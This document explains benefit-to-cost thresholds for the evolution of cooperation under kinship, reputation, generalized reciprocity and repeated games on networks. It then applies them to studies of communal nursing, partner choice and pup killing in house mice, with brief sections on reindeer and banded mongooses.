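The result changes if one player can help more cheaply than the other. Suppose that, at a cost of 1, the stronger player can give a benefit of 4 and the weaker player a benefit of 1.6. The formulas of Zhang and colleagues then give these thresholds:

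| relationship | r | w needed for both to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| unrelated | 0 | 0.63 |
| first cousins | 1/8 | 0.34 |
| full siblings | 1/2 | none is enough |
| identical twins | 1 | any |

Between siblings, helping raises the stronger player's inclusive fitness in every round, because 0.5 × 4 is more than 1. The weaker player gains from defecting, because 0.5 × 1.6 is less than 1. The stronger player could punish defection only by withholding help, which would lower its own inclusive fitness, so the weaker player has no reason to fear punishment. Unequal siblings may therefore cooperate less than unequal strangers, and the more productive sibling ends up worse off, losing 1 per round while the other receives 4.

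This conclusion assumes that players always help when helping is advantageous in a single round. In the example, the stronger player's payoff, including its share in the sibling's, is 1 per round if it helps alone and 2.1 if both help. It would therefore gain from a threat that made its sibling help. Short punishments followed by a return to cooperation might achieve this if the siblings meet often enough. Zhang and colleagues' evolutionary simulations support their prediction, but they included only unconditional cooperation, permanent defection and the grim strategy, so they did not test short punishments.

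### Reputation

People also help strangers whom they may never meet again. In indirect reciprocity, an individual who helps earns a good reputation and receives help from third parties. Nowak's 2006 paper treats this with almost the same calculation as repeated encounters. Let q be the probability of knowing another individual's reputation. A cooperator helps unless it knows that the other is a defector, so it helps a defector with probability 1 − q. Among cooperators, a defector earns b(1 − q) and a cooperator earns b − c. Cooperation is stable if

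q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator must know the reputation of more than a third of its partners. Dividing the payoffs by 1 − q gives the table for repeated encounters, with q in place of w. The stricter thresholds therefore carry over too, so q must exceed 1/2 for cooperators to be more likely than defectors to take over, and 3/5 for a single cooperator's fixation probability to exceed 1/N.

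The rule assumes that reputations correctly identify defectors. The simplest way to assign them is image scoring, in which anyone who helps gains a good reputation and anyone who refuses gains a bad one. But then a cooperator who refuses to help a defector also gains a bad reputation. If a bad reputation loses a player more than c in future help, it is better to help everyone, including defectors. If it loses them less, it is better to help no one. Either way, helping only those with a good reputation is not the best strategy, although cooperation depends on it. Unconditional cooperators can then spread, and defectors can exploit them.

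The remedy is to judge an act by its recipient too, so that refusing to help someone with a bad reputation does not harm one's own. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, credit Ohtsuki and Iwasa with finding the "leading eight", a set of such norms that are stable under a wide range of conditions. Applying these norms takes more information, because an observer must know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did.

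### Three kinds of reciprocity together

People can also help a third person because someone helped them, which researchers call generalized or upstream reciprocity. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, put all three kinds into one model. In a population of n players, random pairs meet while the others watch, mistaking cooperation for defection or the reverse with probability ε. Each player regards every other as good or bad and helps the good ones. Strategies differ in whether a player updates its opinion of another after their own encounters, after watching that player deal with others, or after being treated well or badly by a third player.

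Here w is the chance that the same two players meet again. Full cooperation can be stable under direct or generalized reciprocity if w > c/b. Under indirect reciprocity the condition is

w > c / [b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)].

The table applies these conditions to a population of 50 with b = 3 and c = 1. The last column gives the highest probability of forgiving a defection at which cooperation remains stable.

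| kind of reciprocity | w needed | highest forgiveness at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| indirect, 1% observation errors | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| indirect, 30% observation errors | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| generalized | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Indirect reciprocity needs hardly any repeated meetings between the same two players, because everyone who sees a defection can punish it. It depends on accurate observation, and if the error rate is above about 34%, no value of w is high enough to sustain cooperation. Generalized reciprocity works only if players almost never forgive, because a defector's victim defects against whomever it meets next, and in a population of 50 that is rarely the original defector.

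Pal and colleagues also simulated evolution with rare mutations, allowing only one kind of reciprocity at a time. At w = 0.5, only indirect reciprocity led to cooperation. At w = 0.99, direct reciprocity led to more cooperation than indirect, and populations using generalized reciprocity still defected. When players could evolve their own mixture and mainly imitated one another, generalized reciprocity often undermined cooperation even under favourable conditions. When they explored new strategies more often, stable cooperation emerged through direct reciprocity, consistent with the effect of mutation that Tkadlec and colleagues found.

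Direct reciprocity is vulnerable because it relies on memory. In simulations in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, tit-for-tat did best as long as players remembered every partner's last move. When they sometimes forgot, a form of indirect reciprocity displaced it.

Dubey and Chakraborty model whether reputation can sustain generalized reciprocity. Their population has defectors, reputation-based players who help only those with a good reputation, and grateful players who pass help on and cooperate a fraction h of the time. In a large well-mixed population of only grateful players and defectors, the grateful players always earn hc less than defectors, so they die out. Reputation-based players can offset this disadvantage because they help grateful players who have a good reputation and refuse defectors. Grateful players earn as much as defectors when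 the share of reputation-based players is hc/(gb), where g is the proportion of grateful players with a good reputation.

Grateful players, reputation-based players and defectors can coexist. With b = 3, c = 1, h = 0.6 and g = 0.5, and with 20% of reputation-based players in good standing, the population settles at 32% grateful players, 40% reputation-based players and 28% defectors. For other values, reputation-based players take over. This calculation treats reputations and gratitude as fixed, although in reality both change with every act.

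Dubey and Chakraborty let them change in simulations of finite populations on networks. The outcome ranged from coexistence to a population of only reputation-based players, depending on whether individuals updated reputations and experiences across the whole population or only locally. Reputation-based players sometimes drove out the grateful ones, but their net effect on cooperation was largely positive.

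## Repeated encounters on networks

Neighbours usually meet more than once, but the network thresholds so far assume that individuals always cooperate or always defect. Most of the thresholds for reciprocity assume that partners meet at random. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022) note in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* that researchers have typically studied the two mechanisms in isolation. Each could make up for the other's weakness, because reciprocity can be stable at a low benefit-to-cost ratio but has trouble getting started among defectors, whereas networks help rare cooperators but often only at a high ratio.

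### Assortment and the cycle of cooperation and defection

Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, simulated repeated games with an unlimited number of possible strategies. Each strategy was a finite state automaton. It had a set of internal states, each with its own move, and the partner's last move determined the next state. With repetition alone, the population kept switching between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more common.

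The swings come from what the team calls indirect invasions. Every strategy has neutral mutants, which earn exactly as much as it does and so can become common by chance. A third strategy can then invade some of these mutants, though it could not have invaded the original. The drift from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, described in the last section, is one example. Among defectors, the neutral mutant may be a player who defects first and then copies the partner. This player will return the cooperation of a later mutant. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen found that indirect invasions account for over 80% of the transitions in populations of more than 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

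Assortment changes both halves of the cycle. As before, r is the probability that a player is guaranteed a partner with the same strategy. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the condition from the last section implies that a few tit-for-tat players can invade defectors if r is above 0.048, so invasion no longer depends on a neutral mutant spreading first.

It also becomes harder for defectors to invade a cooperative population. Suppose that a share y of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest plays tit-for-tat, so that everyone earns 20 per encounter. A rare defector earns 30 from an unconditional cooperator, 3 from a tit-for-tat player and nothing from another defector, so its average payoff is (1 − r)(3 + 27y). Defectors spread only if this exceeds 20.

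| assortment r | can a few tit-for-tat players invade defectors? | share of unconditional cooperators at which defectors can invade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 63% |
| 0.05 | yes | 67% |
| 0.1 | yes | 71% |
| 0.2 | yes | 81% |
| 1/3 | yes | 100% |

At r = 0.05 the second effect is small, so slight assortment helps mostly by shortening periods of defection. In the simulations, a small amount of assortment was enough for conditional strategies to sustain high levels of cooperation.

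*Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), a press release on the study, reports that too much repetition can reduce cooperation where the population structure already makes cooperation very likely, because reciprocity can also protect less cooperative strategies. For example, let r = 1/2, b = 3 and c = 1. In a single encounter rb exceeds c, so unconditional cooperators take over. Now suppose that encounters are very long and that everyone cooperates in every other round, but defects for good against anyone who departs from this pattern. These players earn 1 per round. An unconditional cooperator earns 2 per round with other unconditional cooperators and about −1 with the alternating players. With r = 1/2 its average is about 0.5, so it cannot spread, and the population remains at half the possible level of cooperation.

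García summed up the recipe for human cooperation as "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition". The release's further claim that structure is necessary for a high level of cooperation is too strong, because Nowak's 2026 simulations reached near-complete cooperation in large populations without any structure. Players in those simulations remembered one round and made occasional mistakes. Such mistakes cause many otherwise neutral mutants to earn more or less than the rest of the population.

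### One formula for any network

Assortment of strength r simplifies network structure. Sun, Su and Wang (2025) model the network explicitly in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*. Each individual plays a repeated donation game with every neighbour, using the same strategy with all of them, and averages the payoffs. Strategies spread by death-birth updating, except that an individual occasionally adopts a random strategy from a fixed set.

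Let τ be the network's critical ratio for a single encounter, which is negative on networks that favour spite. If the games are endless and free of mistakes, the critical ratio becomes

(5τ + 1)/(τ + 5) if players react only to the partner's last move,

(529τ + 239)/(239τ + 529) if they remember both players' last moves.

With τ = 10, these are 51/15 = 3.4 and 5,529/2,919 ≈ 1.9. As τ grows, they rise toward 5 and 529/239 ≈ 2.2.

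| network | τ | reacting to the partner | remembering both moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large, 4 neighbours each | 4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| very large, 10 neighbours each | 10 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 50 individuals, 10 neighbours each | 16 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| star | infinite | 5 | 2.2 |
| 50 individuals, 30 neighbours each | −144 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| well-mixed, 11 individuals | −10 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| well-mixed, 5 individuals | −4 | none | 4.4 |

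Repeated encounters help cooperation most on networks that otherwise support it least. They make cooperation possible even on networks that would favour spite in single encounters, provided that τ is below −5 for players who react to the partner or below −2.2 for players who remember both moves. The formulas agreed with simulations of 50 individuals with an average of 10 or 30 neighbours, on regular networks and on networks with hubs.

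The rule w > c/b is the condition for reciprocators to resist defectors. These thresholds instead mark where cooperation becomes favoured, which Sun and colleagues define as more than half of all moves being cooperative in the long run, when selection is weak and random exploration is rare. Under weak selection, every strategy in the set is almost equally common, so a population just above the threshold may cooperate only slightly more than half the time. The threshold of 5 is therefore compatible with tit-for-tat being stable at much lower ratios.

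### Where the 5 comes from

A strategy that reacts to the partner's last move consists of an opening move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection. Each is either cooperation or defection, so there are eight strategies. After the opening, two of them always cooperate and two always defect. Another two, tit-for-tat and a version that opens with defection, copy the partner's last move. The last two do the opposite of the partner's last move.

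When exploration is rare, the population nearly always uses a single strategy, so the overall level of cooperation depends on how much each strategy cooperates with its own kind. Unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players cooperate among themselves in every round, contrarians do so half the time, and defectors and copiers that open with defection almost never do. The average across these strategies is one half, so cooperation exceeds one half if selection favours the strategies that cooperate more among themselves.

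Write a<sub>ij</sub> for what strategy i earns against strategy j. Under weak selection, i is likelier to replace j than the reverse if

σ(a<sub>ii</sub> − a<sub>jj</sub>) > a<sub>ji</sub> − a<sub>ij</sub>, where σ = (τ + 1)/(τ − 1).

For cooperators and defectors in a single encounter, this condition becomes σ(b − c) > b + c, which is equivalent to b/c > τ when τ is positive. In a repeated game, b − c is multiplied by how much more i cooperates with itself than j does with itself, and b + c by how much more i cooperates with j than j does with i. Summing over all pairs, each weighted by the first difference, gives the following totals.

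| contests | multiplies σ(b − c) | multiplies b + c | multiplies σ(b − c) if mistakes are rare but possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| unconditional cooperators against unconditional defectors | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| contrarians against either of these | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| copiers against all others and each other | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| total | 12 | 8 | 8 |

If players make no mistakes, cooperation is favoured when 12σ(b − c) > 8(b + c). For τ = 10, σ is 11/9 and the condition becomes b/c > 3.4, as before. The whole gain comes from the copiers. They differ in how well they do among themselves, but they don't exploit others or let others exploit them for long.

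The last column shows why the gain is fragile. With rare mistakes, two copiers that open with defection cooperate half the time, as do two tit-for-tat players. Both totals are then 8, and the condition is the same as for a single encounter. Sun and colleagues find that any nonzero error rate has this effect on deterministic strategies that react only to the partner.

This result depends partly on the contrarians, which seem unlikely in practice. Leaving them out of the same calculation gives a critical ratio at τ = 10 of 2.1 without mistakes and 3.4 with rare mistakes, so repetition still helps. As in the simulations of reciprocity in unstructured populations, the result depends on which strategies exploration can produce.

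### A single indicator

Sun and colleagues show that the threshold has the same form for every set of strategies they consider:

(b/c)\* = (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L).

The indicator L depends on the strategies, the continuation probability and the error rate, but not on the network. It is 5 in the first case above and about 2.2 in the second. If L is infinite, repetition makes no difference and the threshold is τ. If L is finite and above 1, repetition helps cooperation, and it helps more when L is smaller. If L is negative, repetition makes cooperation harder.

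For positive τ and L above 1, the formula is equivalent to

(b + c)/(b − c) < [(τ + 1)/(τ − 1)] × [(L + 1)/(L − 1)],

so the effects of the network and of repetition multiply. The left side is 2 for a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, and falls towards 1 as the ratio grows. A network with τ = 10 contributes a factor of 1.22. Endless repetition contributes 1.5 if players react to the partner and 2.65 if they remember both moves, which is why it matters more than the network in most rows of the table.

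Longer relationships usually lower the threshold L. At τ = 10, for example, L is 4.6 when games last two rounds on average and 3.4 when they are endless. The exception is the set of eight strategies, for which L falls from 8.5 at w = 0.5 to a minimum of about 4.9 near w = 0.9, then rises slightly to 5 in an endless game.

Longer memory also lowers L in endless games, where remembering both players' moves always works better than remembering only the partner's. Strategies that react only to the partner do better when encounters are short, because there is too little history for a long memory to use, and when mistakes are frequent. For deterministic strategies that remember one round of both players' moves, L is positive at low error rates but negative at higher ones, where repetition harms cooperation. Deterministic strategies generally do better than those that choose at random with fixed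 probabilities.

Sun and colleagues present the benefit of memory as a challenge to earlier work by Press and Dyson, but the two results are compatible. Press and Dyson suggested that a longer memory gives no advantage against an opponent with a short one. They considered a contest between two players, whereas Sun and colleagues compare populations that draw on different sets of strategies. A larger set can contain more strategies that cooperate with each other without being exploited, even if none of them beats a simpler opponent.

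### Games whose stakes change

Past behaviour can also matter when nobody remembers it. If two farmers both maintain a shared canal, they will have more water next year than if either neglects it. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* models such cases on networks. Individuals always cooperate or always defect, as in the models of single encounters, but each link has its own game. Mutual cooperation leads to a game in which help is worth b₁, and any other outcome leads to one in which help is worth a smaller amount, b₂. The cost c is the same in both games.

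Once the games have adjusted to the players, two cooperators earn b₁ − c each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns b₂. This is the donation game with synergy from the section on relatives, with the difference Δb = b₁ − b₂ as the bonus for mutual cooperation. Using these payoffs in the rule with σ gives the condition for cooperators to be likelier than defectors to take over. When τ is positive, it is

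b₁/c > τ − (τ − 1)/2 × Δb/c.

At τ = 10, a difference equal to the cost lowers the threshold from 10 to 5.5. If the difference is twice the cost, the threshold is 1 for any τ.

It is harder for a single cooperator's fixation probability to exceed 1/N, because a rare cooperator seldom has a cooperating partner and so seldom earns the bonus. The table gives both thresholds for b₁/c when Δb = c.

| network | one fixed game | changing stakes, fixation probability above 1/N | changing stakes, cooperators likelier to take over |
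|---|---|---|---|
| a network with hubs | 9.92 | 6.84 | 5.46 |
| large ceiling fan | 8 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| two large stars joined at the hubs | 2.5 | 1.92 | 1.75 |

On the network with hubs, a benefit of 7 after mutual cooperation and 6 otherwise, at a cost of 1, therefore favours cooperation by either criterion. A fixed benefit of 7 would not, even though help would be worth at least as much in every encounter. The lower benefit reduces what a defector gains from a cooperator but not what two cooperators gain from each other. If the benefit instead changes at random between 6 and 7, only its average matters, and that cannot reach the required 9.92.

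These formulas are approximate because they treat each link's game as already adjusted to the current strategies. Simulations on the network with hubs matched them closely.

The effect reverses in the snowdrift game, where one player's work benefits both, as in clearing a road they both need, and two workers share the cost. A lone cooperator also receives b₂, so a lower stake harms cooperators who work alone too. With Δb = c, the threshold for b₁/c rises from 0.89 to 1.07 on two large joined stars and from 1.13 to 1.52 on a large ceiling fan.

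In the donation game, pairwise comparison never favours cooperation on regular networks when the game is fixed, but it can when the stakes change. If the population is much larger than both the number of neighbours and b₂, cooperators are more likely than defectors to take over when Δb/c exceeds 2. For a population of 100 and b₂ = 100, Δb must be about four times the cost.

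## Communal nursing: mothers who share a nest

Female house mice often put their litters in one nest and nurse all the pups together for about three weeks, which biologists call communal nursing. This is a public goods game because each mother's milk reaches every pup in the nest. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio depends on how the pups divide the milk and, because the mothers are often relatives, on how closely related they are.

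### The threshold for a joint nest

Suppose a mother produces some extra milk. The cost to her, c, is the later offspring she gives up because lactation uses so much energy. The benefit, b, is the total gain to the pups, which grow faster and survive better. If a fraction s of the pups are hers and all pups share the milk equally, her own receive sb and the others (1 − s)b.

Hamilton's rule weights each benefit by relatedness. Let r be the mother's relatedness to the other pups divided by her relatedness to her own, so that her own pups count 1. A mother's relatedness is 1/2 to her own pups and 1/4 to a full sister's, which makes r = 1/2 for sisters. Scaled in this way, r equals the relatedness between the two mothers, as long as the fathers are not relatives of theirs. Giving the milk pays if

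b[s + (1 − s)r] > c,

so the critical ratio is 1/[s + (1 − s)r]. For two mothers it takes these values:

| mother's share of the pups, s | unrelated partner (r = 0) | half-sister (r = 1/4) | full sister (r = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 | 2.29 | 1.6 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.33 |
| 3/4 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.14 |

When milk has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, a mother with a quarter of the pups in a shared nest loses by giving it if she and her partner are unrelated. Her own pups receive only 0.75 for each unit of milk that costs her 1, while her partner's pups receive 2.25 for each unit her partner gives at the same cost. If the mothers are sisters, each unit they give is worth 1.875 to her and 2.625 to her partner, so both gain by giving it.

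The benefit-to-cost threshold also depends on the number of mothers. With n unrelated mothers and equal litters, the threshold is n, which is Taylor's condition for altruism among neighbours. With n full sisters, it is 2n/(n + 1), which is 1.33 for two sisters, 1.5 for three and always less than 2.

The rule assumes that benefits add up and that milk goes equally to all pups, whoever their mother is, but each further portion of milk probably helps less than the one before. Suppose that successive portions cost 1 each and bring benefits of 5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2, with the partner's milk held constant. A mother with half the pups should give three portions if her partner is unrelated and five if they are sisters. A mother with a quarter of the pups should give one portion if her partner is unrelated and four if they are sisters. The rule therefore predicts that a mother gives less milk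 when fewer of the pups are hers or when her partner is unrelated.

### Following the milk

The time a mouse spends nursing is a poor measure of how much milk she gives. Green, Franco and colleagues (2023), in *Cryptic kin discrimination during communal lactation in mice favours cooperation between relatives*, traced the milk instead. They fed the two mothers in each nest different heavy forms of the amino acid lysine, one with four deuterium atoms and the other with nine. Each mother wore an electronic tag, and her feeder moved the food out of reach when the other mouse entered. After seven days, the team measured the two labels in a protein from each pup's heart to find what share of its milk had come from each mother. They estimated each mother's total milk from the food she ate, since mice do not store energy for lactation in advance.

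The experiment included eight pairs of sisters and eight pairs of unrelated females who had lived together for at least a month. Together they had 158 pups. How much a mother ate depended on the total number of pups in the nest (p = 0.0007), not on how many were hers (p = 0.26). This contradicts the first prediction. A mother with a small share of the pups worked as hard as her partner, so she ate more for each pup of her own. The most exploited female, who had an unrelated partner, ate 31.9 g of food per pup of her own over the week. The least exploited, whose partner was her sister, ate 3.9 g.

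The second prediction also failed. Pups of sisters and of unrelated mothers reached the same total weight, but the unrelated pairs used 18% more energy. Each day, an unrelated pair ate 17.8 g and a pair of sisters ate 14.4 g. Per pup of her own, a female needed 15.0 g with an unrelated partner and 11.4 g with a sister. The cause of the difference is unclear. Pups in both kinds of nest were alone for about a quarter of the time, so the difference was not due to pups of unrelated mothers spending more time alone and getting cold.

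In the threshold, relatedness changes only how much the other pups count, but these results suggest that it also changes the cost. If a portion of milk has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 between sisters, an 18% higher cost between unrelated females lowers the ratio to 2.54, and unrelated females also need a higher ratio. However, a higher energy cost may not reduce fitness by the same proportion, since a mouse with plenty of food may lose few later offspring by eating more.

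The sisters had also grown up together, whereas the unrelated females met as adults, so part of the sisters' advantage may come from familiarity rather than relatedness. *Female nursing partner choice in a population of wild house mice* (Harrison, Lindholm and colleagues, 2018) cites a laboratory study in which growing up together affected a female's lifetime reproductive success more than genetic relatedness did.

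### How equal the sharing is

The assumption that pups share milk regardless of parentage was fairly accurate. Pups received 3% more milk from their own mother than the mothers' food intake predicted (p = 0.047), and the bias was no larger when the mothers were unrelated. If two unrelated mothers have litters of equal size, a bias of this size lowers the critical ratio only from 2 to about 1.94.

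The pups' age mattered more. When a nest held more pups than one mother's ten teats could serve, the younger litter received about 10% less milk than expected from an unrelated partner, but no less than expected from an aunt. Younger pups that missed this milk grew more slowly. In the formula, s should therefore be a mother's share of the milk's benefit rather than her share of the pups. If her pups are half of the nest but receive 40% of the benefit, her critical ratio with an unrelated partner is 2.5 instead of 2.

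Sisters divided the work less equally than unrelated partners did (p = 0.038). Green and colleagues had predicted this, because a female should be more willing to make up for a sister who gives little. The thresholds support this reasoning. With equal litters, making up the shortfall is worthwhile for a sister above a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.33, but for an unrelated partner only above 2. However, the sister who worked harder in a pair ate only about as much as the female who worked less in an unrelated pair.

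The exploitation could still be severe. In one nest of eight pups, the mother of the older litter gave little milk and her sister fed both litters. The older pups grew at the normal rate, while the sister's own pups, four days younger, grew very slowly. *The oxytocin connection*, an account of another study, reports that cooperating sisters with more of the hormone oxytocin had more equal reproductive success and a higher combined total. Inequality between sisters therefore does not seem to be a feature of the most successful cooperation.

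### A search for punishment

If mothers with few pups in the nest lose by giving milk, something must keep them from giving less, possibly punishment by their partners. Ferrari and König (2017), in *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice*, looked for such punishment in descendants of wild mice. They put together 25 pairs of unrelated, unfamiliar females, since conflict should be greatest between strangers. Twelve pairs fought and had to be separated before either female gave birth. Eleven of the others each formed a communal nest, with 12 pups on average.

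The researchers then made one female in each pair "lazy" by shutting her in a separate part of the cage, once for 4 hours and once for 12. As a control, they did the same when the pair had no pups. If partners punish a mother who gives no milk, the returning female should have met more aggression when there were pups to feed, but she did not. Her partner was, if anything, friendlier than on the day before, and equally so whether or not the pair had pups.

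A mother whose partner was absent also did not nurse more to compensate. This may explain why punishment is unnecessary, since a mother who stops feeding the nest harms her own pups too unless her partner replaces the milk. A punisher would also risk driving her partner away and having to feed both litters alone. Ferrari and König suggest that mothers may also be unable to give less. The number of pups that suckle determines how much milk a mouse produces, so she may have little control over the amount once the litters are mixed. That would explain why milk production followed the total number of pups in Green and colleagues' experiment.

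The experiment is a limited test of punishment. The absent female had not chosen to leave, and her partner could smell and hear her through the barrier. Wild pups in communal nests are alone for 11.7 hours a day on average, so a female may not treat her partner's absence of 4 or even 12 hours as a failure to help. The 11 pairs were also the ones that had tolerated each other from the start. Females might still compensate after several days, because milk production takes time to increase.

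### Unequal litters

A mother who cannot adjust her milk can still choose whom to share a nest with. Manuela Ferrari, Anna Lindholm and Barbara König tested whether females avoid partners with larger or smaller litters, as described in the University of Zurich press release *Mice cooperate if they benefit* (2016). They kept pairs of sisters with a male and reduced one sister's litter before birth using a genetic element found in wild mice. Embryos that inherit the element from both parents die. According to *A genetic tool to manipulate litter size*, when both parents carry one copy, their litters are about 40% smaller than those of other couples.

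The sisters formed fewer communal nests when one of them had a reduced litter than when their litters were similar, which is consistent with the threshold. If one litter is 40% smaller than the other, its mother has 37.5% of the pups, and her critical ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.45 with a sister and from 2 to 2.67 with an unrelated partner.

For sisters, however, the rise is small, so it would discourage cooperation only if the value of extra milk were already close to the threshold. Otherwise, any response to unequal litters would need another explanation. The sister with more pups has a lower threshold than before, 1.23, so she should be more willing to share. Ferrari interprets this as females adjusting to the risk of exploitation. Sharing a nest is also a larger decision than giving one more portion of milk, because a female who joins accepts the other litter for weeks and cannot undo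 the choice.

### Killing the first-born pups

Another mouse killed some of the pups of the first female to give birth, whether the litters were equal or unequal. Harrison and colleagues note that pregnant females are known to kill pups already in a nest before giving birth there. Once the litters are mixed, a mother cannot tell which pups are hers, so she can kill pups without risking her own only before she gives birth there. The second female therefore often ends up with the larger share of the pups.

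The threshold assumes that s is fixed, but a mother can raise her s by killing the other mother's pups. Suppose two sisters would have six pups each, and the second kills two of the first's. Her share rises from 50% to 60%, and her critical ratio for giving milk falls from 1.33 to 1.25. Each dead pup was worth half as much to her as one of her own. The remaining pups are worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8 on average, so killing raises her inclusive fitness if they gain more than 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, of the benefit that the dead pups would have received from the milk.

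If the partner is unrelated, a female benefits from killing her partner's pups whenever the survivors gain anything. The calculation predicts less killing among relatives, but explains why it can happen among sisters when milk is short. Equal litters do not prevent killing, because a female with half the pups still gains by having more than half. Green and colleagues found that pups weighed less in larger joint litters, so dead pups do leave more for the others, but how much this improves survival is unknown.

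### Choosing a partner in a barn

Since 2002 Barbara König's group in Zurich has followed house mice that live freely in an old barn. Electronic tags on the mice and antennas on the nest boxes record which females meet. In *Communal nursing in wild house mice is not a by-product of group living* (2014), Weidt, Lindholm and König used two years of these records and found that females nursed communally in only 33% of the cases in which a partner was available. They did so only with females they had shared nest boxes with before.

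Harrison and colleagues studied the same population when it was denser. In 2008 and 2009, 276 litters had a mother with at least one possible partner, meaning another female in her home area who had given birth in the previous 16 days. Of these mothers, 38.4% nursed communally, although they had 3.6 possible partners on average and some had up to 15. If females settled in nest boxes at random, the chance of a communal nest would equal the share of boxes already occupied by a litter. The actual chance was lower, at about 30% on the fitted curve when 40% of the boxes were occupied, so females were choosing whether to share a nest rather than sharing because of crowding.

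The team had full information on 34 choices of a partner and 40 decisions to nurse alone. A female was more likely to be chosen if her pups were young (2.7 days old on average, against 8.0 days for those passed over) and if she had spent more time with the female choosing in the month before the birth (about twice as much). The preference for young pups makes sense if older nestmates take more than their share of the milk.

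Relatedness did not significantly affect which partner a female chose (0.30 for chosen partners, 0.26 for those passed over). For equal litters, these figures give critical ratios of 1.54 and 1.59. A study of 34 choices could not detect the effect of so small a difference, so the result is not strong evidence against the threshold. Most of the females in a home area were relatives anyway. However, females nursed communally more often when their possible partners were more closely related to them on average (0.235 against 0.192, p = 0.033).

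*Communal nesting patterns in mice implicate MHC genes in kin recognition* (1992) found that females in seminatural enclosures preferred nesting partners who shared their versions of certain immune genes, which affect body odour. Harrison and colleagues suggest that mice may judge kinship from a few such genes, in which case relatedness averaged over the whole genome would not reveal the preference.

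The result for litter size is harder to reconcile with the threshold. Females' litters differed from those of their chosen partners by 3.7 pups on average, and from those of the partners they passed over by 2.9. The difference was not significant, but it is the opposite of what the threshold predicts. A gap of 3.7 pups is also large for a population with 4.6 pups per litter. A mother with three pups who joins one with seven has a critical ratio of 1.96 at a relatedness of 0.3, compared with 1.54 for equal litters. Unequal litters should therefore have deterred females much more than a slightly less related partner, as they did in the laboratory.

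The counts may be misleading. The researchers checked the boxes only every 8 to 12 days and found 28% of the litters within three days of birth. A female might have killed some of her partner's pups before the researchers counted them. The inequality could therefore be a result of sharing a nest rather than something the female accepted when she joined it.

### Benefits other than milk

Communal nests also benefit mothers at no cost. In *Nest attendance of lactating females in a wild house mouse population*, Auclair, König and colleagues (2014) found that mothers in the barn who shared a nest spent less time in it than solitary mothers spent in theirs, yet their pups were not left alone for longer. A mother gains time to forage whether or not her partner is a relative.

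Protection from males may matter more. Male house mice kill the newborn pups of females they have not mated with, the magazine Horizons reports from the barn. *Socially mediated polyandry* found that pups survived better in nests where the litters had several fathers, but that the number of mothers made no difference. Having several fathers probably helps because a male who has mated with one of the mothers risks killing his own young if he attacks the mixed litter. Of the single-father litters raised in communal nests, 85% shared the nest with a litter by a different male.

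A benefit of this kind does not need to exceed a threshold, because the mother gives up nothing to get it. It can make a joint nest worthwhile even for a female who has a net loss from the milk she gives there. Its size remains uncertain. *High laboratory mouse pre-weaning mortality associated with litter overlap, advanced dam age* notes that two studies of the barn population reached opposite conclusions, one that pups died more often with each additional litter in the nest and the other that they survived better in communal nests.

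Harrison and colleagues cite laboratory work in which two females together had more offspring over a lifetime than solitary females, but groups of three or more had fewer. The benefit-to-cost threshold rises with the number of mothers, so a limit on group size is expected, but for full sisters it rises only from 1.33 with two mothers to 1.5 with three. Competition within the nest probably explains more of the drop in offspring. Rusu and Krackow kept females in threes and found that sisters bred communally more often than non-sisters, but that the dominant females had most of the surviving young.

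Many females share a nest because they would do worse alone. Green and colleagues report that older, more experienced mothers raise more pups per surviving litter when they nurse alone, but that in a crowded population most females succeeded in raising young only in a joint nest. Those females would lose the litter if they didn't share, and the cost of feeding another mother's pups may be small in comparison.

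### Reindeer

A reindeer cow has a single calf and recognises it, so she can feed it and push other calves away. When she lets another calf suckle, none of that milk goes to her own, so s = 0 and the condition becomes rb > c. If the other calf is unrelated, no benefit is large enough to meet this condition.

In 2015 Sacha Engelhardt and colleagues reported that semi-domesticated reindeer cows in Finland seemed to nurse the calves of cows that nursed theirs. Direct reciprocity can favour such help when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds 1/w, where w is the chance of a further exchange. If the benefit of milk to a calf is twice the cost to the cow, she gains by nursing when that chance exceeds one half, which is plausible for cows in the same herd over a summer.

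Cows could nurse each other's calves without keeping track of favours. Two cows that graze close together have more chances to do so, and some calves steal milk from cows that fail to notice them. A stronger test of whether cows keep track would be to prevent one cow from nursing for a time and check whether the other then refuses the first cow's calf. Ferrari and König did this kind of experiment with mice and found no retaliation.

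### Banded mongooses

Banded mongooses, small African carnivores that live in groups, are closer to the joint nest in the formula. Several females in a group give birth at about the same time, often on the same night, and the adults raise the pups as one litter. Because the births coincide, the mothers cannot tell which pups are theirs.

In 2021 Harry Marshall and colleagues published an experiment on wild groups of banded mongooses in Uganda. They gave extra food to half of the pregnant females in each group, which made the pups' birth weights more unequal. The fed mothers could have passed on their advantage by favoring their own pups if they had recognized them, but they gave extra care to the pups of the unfed mothers. The smaller pups caught up, and the pups of fed and unfed mothers were about equally likely to survive to adulthood.

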